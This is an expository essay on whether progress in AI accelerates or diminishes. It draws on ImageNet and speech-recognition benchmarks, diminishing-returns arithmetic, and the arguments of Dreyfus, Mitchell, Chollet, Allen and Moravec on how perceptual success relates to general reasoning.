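# Narrow Perceptual Progress and General Reasoning: Do Returns in AI Accelerate or Diminish?

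## The question and the terms needed to state it

The dispute over whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up or slows down took its present form in the 2010s, when computer systems matched people on the standard tests of recognising objects in photographs and speech in telephone calls. Some observers took this as a sign that machines would soon reason as well as people in any subject. Others thought that researchers had made the easy gains first and that a long slowdown would follow.

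### Images and speech

The clearest record of those gains comes from the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain how they ran it. Every team trained its system on the same 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories such as "abacus" or "Border collie". The organisers then scored the system on 100,000 photographs whose labels they had withheld. They let a system name five categories per photograph because a photograph often shows several things but carries only one label. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among the five.

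The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto cut it to 16.4% with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that are adjusted little by little as it trains on examples. Their network had 60 million of these numbers. The runner-up, which still relied on image features designed by hand, got 26.2% of the photographs wrong. Two years later almost every team used neural networks.

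| Date | System | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.42% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.66% |
| February 2015, outside the contest | PReLU-nets (Microsoft Research) | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft Research) | 3.57% |
| For comparison | One trained person | 5.1% |

The human score that machines passed in 2015 should be treated with some care, because it came from one diligent person taking a rather unusual test. In the study by Russakovsky and colleagues, this person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with 13 example photographs of every category to consult. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. About 60% of the first person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between the contest's 120 or so kinds of dog, or from not realising that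 a category was on the list. GoogLeNet also failed on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and on photographs with colour filters, which the human rarely got wrong.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported in February 2015 that a machine vision system had passed human accuracy on ImageNet. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), instead credits ResNet, which the same four Microsoft researchers entered in that year's ImageNet competition and which won in December. They warned that their February result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Their system could identify a coucal, which most people would just call a bird, but it did badly on categories such as "spotlight", where it got 38% of the images wrong. They thought that recognizing such categories can require context or background knowledge,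 so some of the remaining errors were on images where perception can depend partly on reasoning.

Speech recognition followed about a year later. The usual test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Systems are scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript as a share of the words spoken. Within a few years the best systems' error rate fell from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) announced that Microsoft's system, at 5.8%, was level with professional transcribers, who made 5.9% errors on the same calls. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the system scored 11.0% and the transcribers 11.3%.

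Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM doubted Microsoft's estimates of human error and made their own in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Microsoft had included the recordings in the ordinary weekly work of a commercial transcription firm. IBM had three transcribers listen several times and a fourth check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system, at 5.5% and 10.3%, did better than Microsoft's on both sets but worse than the best transcriber, slightly on Switchboard and substantially on CallHome. The paper adds that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training recordings, which lowers the measured error rate of any system that has memorised how they talk.

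The gains were still large, but the claim that machines "matched people" holds only for specific tests and for specific people working with a certain amount of care.

### Perceptual, narrow and general

Perceptual tasks involve recognising what is in an image, a sound or other sensory data. Labelling a photograph and transcribing a telephone call are examples. Both are also narrow tasks, meaning single, well-defined tasks on which a system can excel without being able to do anything else. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories cannot explain why a spotlight hangs above a stage, or add two numbers. Chess is narrow but not perceptual, because the program receives the position of every piece as exact data and has nothing to recognise.

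General reasoning means drawing conclusions over many steps on unfamiliar problems in any subject. A person or machine is reasoning when it reads a new contract and works out from the clauses and a few dates whether a payment is late and who owes what. The reasoning is general if the same person or machine can also find the fault in a failing computer program and determine whether a mathematical argument is valid.

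Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level general intelligence, is the ability to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people do. A system that could replace an accountant one day and a molecular biologist the next, with no loss of quality, would qualify. Forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, so a predicted date means little without the definition behind it.

Most systems that now attempt general reasoning are language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and produce text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The ImageNet systems learned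 instead from pictures that people had already labeled.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about where image recognition was leading usually mix three questions.

Does work on perception carry over to reasoning? Carry-over is improvement on one kind of task that comes from methods, tools or training meant for another. It clearly happened between perceptual tasks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that they expected the ResNet design to be useful outside vision, and within a year Xiong and colleagues had put a version of it into their speech recogniser, alongside another network design from the ImageNet contest. Expecting carry-over from perception to reasoning is riskier, because a proof, unlike a photograph or a recording, is not a signal to recognise.

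What people find easy is a poor guide to what machines find easy, so the fact that people see without effort but have to work at algebra doesn't show that reasoning is harder than perception for machines. The ImageNet annotators could spend several minutes identifying the breed of a single dog, a kind of image that GoogLeNet seldom got wrong, yet they never missed the small objects that GoogLeNet failed to recognize.

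The question of whether progress speeds up or slows down applies to both perception and reasoning. For perception, the ImageNet figures alone support either answer. From 2012 to 2015 the winning error rate fell by 4.7 percentage points, then 5.1, then 3.1, which looks like a slowdown. As a share of the previous year's errors, those drops were 29%, 43% and 46%, which looks like a speedup.

The answers can come in almost any combination. If every technique from image recognition helps with reasoning, but reasoning is a thousand times harder, machines may still need decades. Progress could also be fast even if nothing carries over, provided that reasoning turns out to be easy once someone tries the right method. Anyone who infers from ImageNet that general reasoning is near is assuming both that the methods transfer and that the remaining problem is not hard enough to cancel the benefit. Pessimists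 who expect a slowdown because the easy gains come first are also assuming that effort will not grow fast enough to keep up the pace as gains get harder.

### Returns per unit of effort, and pace per year

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort, money or computing power yields a smaller gain than the last. The pace of progress is the gain per year. A small example shows why a finding about returns doesn't determine the pace, though people often assume it does.

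If each step forward in a field takes twice the effort of the one before (1 unit, then 2, then 4, then 8), returns diminish steeply. The pace of progress depends on how much effort people put in each year.

| How yearly effort changes | Effort in years 1 to 4 | Steps completed in years 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Doubles every year | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
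| Quadruples every year | 3, 12, 48, 192 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Grows by a larger factor each year | 1, 6, 56, 960 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

With flat effort, each step takes twice as long as the last (1, 2, 4, then 8 years), so the fourth arrives at the end of year 15. If effort doubles every year, a step arrives every year for as long as the doubling lasts. If effort quadruples every year, the pace is higher but still steady. The pace keeps rising only if the growth rate of effort also rises, as in the last row, where yearly effort grows sixfold, then about ninefold, then seventeenfold.

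In the table, the first *n* steps together take 2^*n* − 1 units of effort, so a total effort of *E* units completes log₂(*E* + 1) steps. When *E* is large, each further step requires roughly doubling the total effort to date, so the number of steps per year is about the number of times that total doubles per year.

So a steady pace is not evidence against diminishing returns, and diminishing returns don't mean progress will slow unless there is some reason to think that effort will stop growing. The example also assumes how the effort needed for each step rises, and that assumption can be challenged. Believers in accelerating returns have in mind the possibility that each step reduces the effort needed for the next, in which case the pace would rise even if total effort stayed flat.

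Error rates in the ImageNet contests fell fast, but the number of teams trying to lower them also grew. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 21 teams took part in the first three contests combined, 24 in 2013 alone, and 36 in 2014. The number of teams is a crude measure of effort, but it is enough to show that error rates alone measure the pace of progress and not the returns on effort.

The difficulty of further progress need not rise smoothly, either. In February 2015 He and colleagues found that they gained nothing by making their networks much deeper, meaning adding many more layers of computation. In one comparison a 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.6%, compared with 13.3% for a 14-layer network, and they made their largest model wider instead. By December they had remedied this by adding shortcuts that carry a signal past a few layers and add it back to those layers' output,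 so that the layers have to learn only a correction to the signal. They then trained networks of up to 152 layers and won the contest. Within a year, a change of design had restored the returns on depth. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how regularly researchers can expect such fixes.

### Benchmarks, the time horizon and the ECI

A benchmark, such as ImageNet or Switchboard, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to perfect that it can no longer separate a good system from a better one. By 2017 the winning ImageNet error was down to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and the organisers closed the classification contest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark also can't separate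 a bad model from a terrible one if both score zero. A benchmark is therefore useful only while models score between these extremes, and they pass through that range quickly.

Long-run comparisons therefore need a measure that can keep rising as models improve. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, though the model may need far less time.

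Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model, much as a chess rating puts players who have never met on one scale. The points mean nothing by themselves, but results on familiar tests give a sense of the scale. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126, and it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150, and it scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues concede that one number per model is an oversimplification, and that a model can do very well on specific benchmarks because its developers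 optimised it for them, with no improvement elsewhere.

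## The argument that the easy gains come first

The case for a slowdown after image and speech recognition rests on three premises:

1. Researchers solve the most tractable problems first.
2. Perceptual tasks were tractable, because labelled examples were plentiful and each answer takes one quick judgement.
3. General reasoning has neither advantage. Nobody has millions of labelled examples of it, and an answer can take hundreds of judgements that build on one another.

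If all three hold, gains in general reasoning will come more slowly than gains in perception did, unless effort grows fast enough to make up the difference. Few critics make the whole argument. Most make only part of it, and some hold the much stronger view that success at narrow tasks is no progress toward general reasoning at all. If gains are only getting smaller, more money and computing power will still get researchers to general reasoning, whereas on the stronger view no amount of spending on the same methods will.

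### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made this argument about machine translation about fifty years before neural networks won ImageNet. In June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full time, and yearly spending had risen from little more than $10,000 to about $3 million. Early programs had turned Russian, German and French texts into something an expert reader could make sense of. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that this had given many researchers the illusion that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, he wrote, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

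Bar-Hillel also believed that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, and he argued for this in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a child finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A program would need an encyclopedia of such facts, and Bar-Hillel dismissed supplying one as fantasy. Language models now routinely handle sentences like this. They learned the facts from text, a possibility he did not consider.

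In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Early success on simple tasks was followed by "diminishing returns, disenchantment, and, in some cases, pessimism". In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A program that proved simple theorems in geometry led its author to predict in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but this did not happen. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how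 complicated language is.

Dreyfus later called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2012 definition of it as the claim that researchers have been moving along a continuum toward AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

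The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is a good objection to inferring eventual success from early success, but it can't show that eventual success won't happen. Early success would also occur if the approach were going to succeed, and the monkey looks foolish only because we already know that climbing trees can't get it to the moon.

### No progress, or progress in shrinking steps

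Dreyfus saw in 1965 that his evidence fitted two explanations. Each gain in AI might be harder than the last, as gains in speed are when approaching the speed of light. Or researchers might be facing a gap that no amount of incremental progress would close.

Accelerating a spacecraft toward the speed of light illustrates diminishing returns. Under special relativity, going from 90% to 99% of the speed of light takes nearly four times as much energy as going from rest to 90%. With enough energy, however, the spacecraft can still reach 99%.

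Dreyfus concluded that AI was close to a gap between the tasks programs could do and those they could not. He thought programs could manage rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and formal problems small enough to calculate through, such as noughts and crosses. He gave them little chance with chess, and none with everyday activities like following a conversation or recognising a distorted pattern. He argued that people do these things using a vague awareness of the whole situation, an ability to tolerate ambiguity and a sense of what is essential, and that no digital computer could have these.

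Dreyfus's account of chess explains why an early success might not extend to harder problems. If a player has 30 legal moves in every position, a program must examine 810,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and about 656 billion to look eight moves ahead. Draughts programs had fewer sequences to examine because the rules force captures and allow few kinds of move. Dreyfus argued that human chess players avoid the problem by noticing at once which part of the board matters and calculating only there. They consider well under 100 positions per move.

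He added that the difference between small and large formal systems is only one of degree but turns out in practice to be one of kind. That is true for a programmer whose computer never gets faster. A programmer whose computing power doubles every couple of years can make fairly steady progress on an exponentially growing problem, which is roughly what happened in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction, mainly by searching vast numbers of positions. Programs later acquired something like the noticing, too. Wollowski (2024) points out in *Alchemy and AI* that the Go program AlphaGo Zero uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions on the board. At least in chess and Go, programs could cross what looked to Dreyfus like a gap by making gradual, if difficult, progress.

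*AI prediction case study 2*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, reassessed Dreyfus's paper in the early 2010s and gave him a mixed score. It judged him impressively right about the cycle of success, excitement, difficulty and stalling, and about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. It judged him wrong that a boundary to progress was near, since digital computers had by then beaten everyone at chess and produced understandable translations of most passages. In its assessment, he had failed to foresee that researchers would invent new methods. One reader objected that he deserved little credit even for the successful part, because a critic who always says "never" is right during every stall.

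In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, his contemporary Papert (1968) ridiculed Dreyfus's later claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

### Mitchell's restatement and Ngo's reply

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the first-step fallacy and listed it first among four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people had described as steps toward general or more human-like AI. She writes that people who see a machine do something amazing in one area often assume that the field is that much closer to general AI. A summary of her talk on the subject, in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), connects this assumption to how people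 speak, because someone who says that a program "reads" when it extracts information from a text may start to credit it with the other things human readers do.

She also explains how a high score can mean less than it seems. Neural networks are prone to shortcut learning, in which they pick up statistical associations in their training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. If most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, for example, a network can score well at identifying cows by detecting grass, then fail to identify one on a beach. Raising its score on similar photographs would not be progress toward a machine that understands what a cow is.

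Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks the obstacle is common sense. She means the basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other living things that infants have, together with the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. Unlike Dreyfus, she thought in 2021 that it was an open question whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. She says no one has shown that narrow success is progress toward generality, which is a weaker claim than saying it isn't progress. She also gives no dates or rates, so it's hard to say which results would count against her view.

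The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with part of this. He thought that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought GPT-3's few-shot learning made it misguided to deny that the model was a step toward general intelligence. A user could give GPT-3 a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, and it would usually supply the French without being retrained for the task. The ImageNet systems needed more labelled photographs and more training for each new set of categories.

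A defender of Mitchell could answer that a few examples in a prompt only show the model which of its existing skills to use. GPT-3 had seen plenty of French during training. Few-shot translation doesn't settle whether such a model can learn something new from a few examples.

Later developments favour Ngo on GPT-3, though perhaps not on Deep Blue. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are later language models in the same line, and GPT-5 solved most of the mock AIME problems, while the first GPT-4 solved almost none. A method that led to this result within a few years was a step toward something broader than predicting text. Deep Blue is a better example of the monkey in the tree, because nobody turned its chess search into a system that could do much else.

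### Whether perception was the easy part

The second fallacy Mitchell describes weakens the argument that the easy gains come first. It is the belief that tasks that are easy for people will be easy for machines, and that hard ones will be hard. She thinks the reverse is often true, an idea known as Moravec's paradox. Chess, Go and complicated mathematical problems proved relatively easy to automate, while making sense of a scene or walking down a crowded pavement proved very hard. If perception is among the hardest things for a machine to do, success at it can't have been an easy gain.

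Dreyfus's survey supports her on this. Of his four fields, only pattern recognition had no simple early successes. In 1965 the best programs could read hand-sent Morse code and learn hand-printed letters. Bar-Hillel had heard that a versatile print reader was five years away, but it had not appeared. Formal reasoning had gone much better. In 1957 a program called the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of mathematical logic, and another program later proved all 52 in under five minutes. Anyone who applied the easy-gains argument in 1965 would have concluded that researchers had already dealt with reasoning and that progress in perception would be slow.

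This exposes a weakness in the first premise. Researchers tend to solve tractable problems first, but if the only evidence that a problem was tractable is that someone solved it, the premise can't be used to predict anything. Wollowski's slides from May 2024 illustrate how easily judgments about which problems are tractable can change. By his account, neural networks had by then overtaken people in three of Dreyfus's four fields, all except problem solving, where computers had made a promising start.

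The 1965 record isn't quite a fair test of the argument, however. Those programs were given their theorems in a formal language with a few exact rules. General reasoning includes working out what the problem is and which facts matter, and Dreyfus put both beyond his boundary. So the early programs may have handled only a small, formal part of reasoning.

Ngo drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same paradox. He argued that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy too. Another participant in the discussion replied that chess and Go have a finite board, set of pieces and number of moves at each turn, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves out an advantage that mathematics shares with games, which is that a computer can check a formal proof as reliably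 as it can check who won a game of Go.

### Labelled examples and quick judgements

The argument yields predictions only if people can recognise tractable problems before anyone has solved them. Andrew Ng, who then led an AI team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese internet company Baidu, offered two signs of tractability. The first is that the task turns an input into a simple response, such as a photograph into a label. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) told business executives that almost all of AI's recent progress came from systems of this kind. The second is that many examples of both the input and the response are available, because building such a system took a huge number of them. A photo tagger required tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser required tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

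His other sign is now known as the one-second rule. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He repeated the rule in an interview for Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2017), with image recognition as the example.

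The rule gives only a sufficient condition for automation, so it implies nothing about tasks that take longer than a second. People often take several minutes to choose a chess move, for example, and computers were already better at it. Ng did think that human intelligence does much more than turn inputs into simple responses, but he wrote only that there was "still no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence and that a breakthrough might well come. These remarks don't commit him to the view that the steps will shrink or that there is a gap.

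Mitchell objects that the rule vastly underestimates unconscious thought. A person can judge in under a second whether a stranger on a video is behaving suspiciously, but only by drawing on years of seeing how people normally behave. Tasks that take a person a second can therefore vary in how hard they are for a machine. The ImageNet results give Mitchell's objection some support, because the "spotlight" photographs that Microsoft's system so often got wrong may have required background knowledge.

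The third premise, about labelled data, has held up less well. Language models train mostly on ordinary text, which needs no labelling because the model learns to predict the next word and the text already contains it. Reinforcement learning removes the need for worked examples on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. This doesn't help much with a question like whether a company should enter a new market, because no test can score the answer and the outcome may take years to arrive. The premise therefore fails for much of mathematics and programming but remains fairly strong elsewhere.

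The other half of the third premise, that reasoning takes many dependent judgements, describes a real difficulty. Suppose that a system gets each step of a problem right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. It then solves an *n*-step problem with probability *p*^*n*.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
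| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 |

A system that is excellent at single judgements can therefore be nearly useless at long problems, so a good recogniser need not be a good reasoner. But the last column counts against expecting a slowdown. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible chain ten times as long, even though on a chart of single judgements it looks like the kind of tiny gain that people take as a sign of diminishing returns. The model also underestimates how long a chain can be, because people and reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back.

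### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, expanded the third premise into a general criticism of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten limits, including that deep learning needs far more examples than people do, does poorly at applying what it learns to changed circumstances, and struggles with open-ended inference. One of its examples is a program that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers made small changes, such as moving the paddle. Mitchell borrows another of Marcus's examples, from a different paper. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of the most challenging domains, and Marcus pointed out that charades, which most people can play, is much harder for AI because it requires acting, language and an understanding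 of what other people are thinking.

Marcus concluded that deep learning would need other techniques to supplement it before anyone could reach AGI, so he expected real progress up to a ceiling. It is hard to say whether he was right. Developers have since given language models automatic checkers, search tools and the ability to write and run programs. These are supplements of a kind, but the main component is still a neural network.

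François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, stated the critics' view most precisely in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire skill, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Two students may get the same mark on an exam, one after ten practice problems and the other after ten thousand. Their marks measure their skill, but the amount of practice they needed is better evidence of how well they would do in another subject. Chollet argued that developers can reach nearly any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data, so skill alone is little evidence of generality.

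On this view, an ImageNet score earned with 1.2 million labelled photographs is weak evidence of progress toward general reasoning. Unlike Dreyfus's monkey analogy, Chollet's definition also provides a standard for strong evidence. If a new system needs less experience than the old one to learn unfamiliar tasks, the field has moved toward generality. If the new system only scores higher after more training, the field may not have moved in that direction. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test this. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got a high score in December 2024, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He revised his judgement of the machines without having to change his definition of intelligence.

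### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect diminishing returns that does not depend on labelled data. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by 2045 there would be a singularity, a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the world beyond recognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They are unlikely to reach a detailed understanding by 2045, because scientific progress would have to accelerate massively.

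Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow rather than accelerate because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to make their theories more complicated, so each advance in understanding takes more work than the one before. They did not say that understanding the brain was impossible, so theirs is the clearest case of arguing that the steps get smaller without also claiming that there is a gap progress cannot cross.

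Cannon (2011) replied in the same month, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that the singularity doesn't require understanding. He argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, and he expected scanning technology to make this possible for the brain. Today's AI did not come from brain scans, but his general point has held up well. Neural networks powered all the major advances of the 2010s, as Mitchell herself notes, while how they reach decisions remained largely opaque. Their designers took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, building from scratch, and used training to get much of what a theory of the brain was supposed to provide.

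The brake may still apply to repairs. Mitchell observed in 2021 that researchers did not fully understand why neural networks break down in situations that differ from their training data. Researchers who don't know why a network fails can't target the cause, so they have to change the data or the design, train the network again and check whether the fault has gone. Each attempt costs more with a larger network.

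## The argument that progress speeds up

People who expected success with images and speech to lead quickly to general reasoning had three separate reasons. Some thought perception was the hard part, so the rest would be comparatively easy. Some thought work on perception would produce methods, hardware and funding that researchers could use on any later task. Others thought that in technology each advance makes later ones come faster, whichever task it starts with.

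### Perception as the hard part

Moravec's paradox, which Mitchell cites, comes from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought it was difficult or impossible to give computers even the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, and explained this by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it only seems difficult because people have not yet mastered it.

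In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. In arithmetic, for example, William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

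*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) estimated how much computing power vision needs. The retina detects edges and motion in a million regions of an image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes over 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec scaled this up to almost 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, which he admitted was a risky extrapolation. From 1960 to 1990, most AI programs had about 1 MIPS, and serious analysis of one image took hours.

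He expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals had. Lizardlike robots with 5,000 MIPS would do simple chores by about 2010. Later generations would learn from rewards, as mice do, and then rehearse actions in a mental simulation, as he thought monkeys do. Only the last generation would reason. Engineers would join existing reasoning programs to the simulation, which would connect the programs' symbols to physical things.

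Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar argument from the history of evolution in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, the great apes only about 18 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive. He therefore built insect-like robots that linked sensing directly to action, without a central model of the world.

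Luc Steels, another AI researcher, accepts part of this in *Intelligence with Representation*. He allows that robots may not need symbolic representations for much of sensing and acting, but argues that representations become crucial on the way to higher cognition. If he is right, adding more of the abilities that make a good robot insect won't produce a robot that can reason.

Even if Brooks was right, the ImageNet results of 2015 did not meet his condition. His creatures had to survive in a changing world, and Moravec's standard was a one-year-old who can crawl across a room. A network that labels photographs does neither, so the results covered only a small part of what Brooks and Moravec considered hard.

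Language models were solving competition mathematics well before anyone sold a robot that could do ordinary housework reliably. This fits Moravec's claim that reasoning is easier for machines than moving about, but not the order in which he expected robots to acquire the two. It also weakens the inference from ImageNet, because if machines can learn to reason from text without first mastering perception, success at perception is little evidence of how close they are to reasoning.

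### What evolution's timetable can show

The evolutionary argument assumes that the time a trait took to evolve indicates how hard it is to build. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, questioned this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a response to an earlier paper by Moravec. He remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps even on single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. The point is stronger on Brooks's dates, because nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so more than 70% of the time since the first cells had passed before any perception of the kind Brooks meant existed.

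Engineers can skip much of that work. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy. Natural selection also wasn't directed at intelligence. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and much of the selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. The time an ability took to evolve is therefore a poor measure of the effort that went into it.

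In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tries to repair the argument. He thinks we should expect a skill to be hard to reproduce only if it is old and has also been under strong selection. Communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. His explanation is that communicating well gave an animal little advantage when others of its species did it badly, so selection for it was weak. Sight and movement meet both conditions. From this he predicted that AI would automate mathematical research and software engineering before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

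The rapid spread of AI in programming since then fits Erdil's prediction but does little to confirm the evolutionary part of it. He also expected tasks with plentiful training data to be automated first, and programmers have put enormous amounts of code online. The same prediction could have been made from the amount of training data alone, without Moravec's argument.

Our own existence may also be weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered about the matter would still live on a planet where it had evolved. Under one of the two main theories of how to reason about such selection effects, the fact that it evolved here therefore can't by itself show that it was easy, but under the other, our existence strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves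 fairly easily.

Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because nothing about our existence required the extra cases. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also have good memories and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman's talk slides, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts, give three ways to read such cases. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step up from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses may instead be the hard one, which is the opposite of what Brooks thought. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to extend.

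The timing of the last step supports Brooks a little. If the step from apes to people were so unlikely that it almost never happened, then on the few planets where it did, it could have come at any time while the planet remained habitable. For Earth, that means roughly another billion years, so it would be quite a coincidence for the step to come within the first 20 million. The step therefore probably wasn't extremely unlikely once there were apes. But an ape can already learn, plan and cooperate, so an engineer who has only an image recogniser starts from much further back.

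The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he argues that nobody has tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy for one and hard for the other. He also points out that vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until around 2012.

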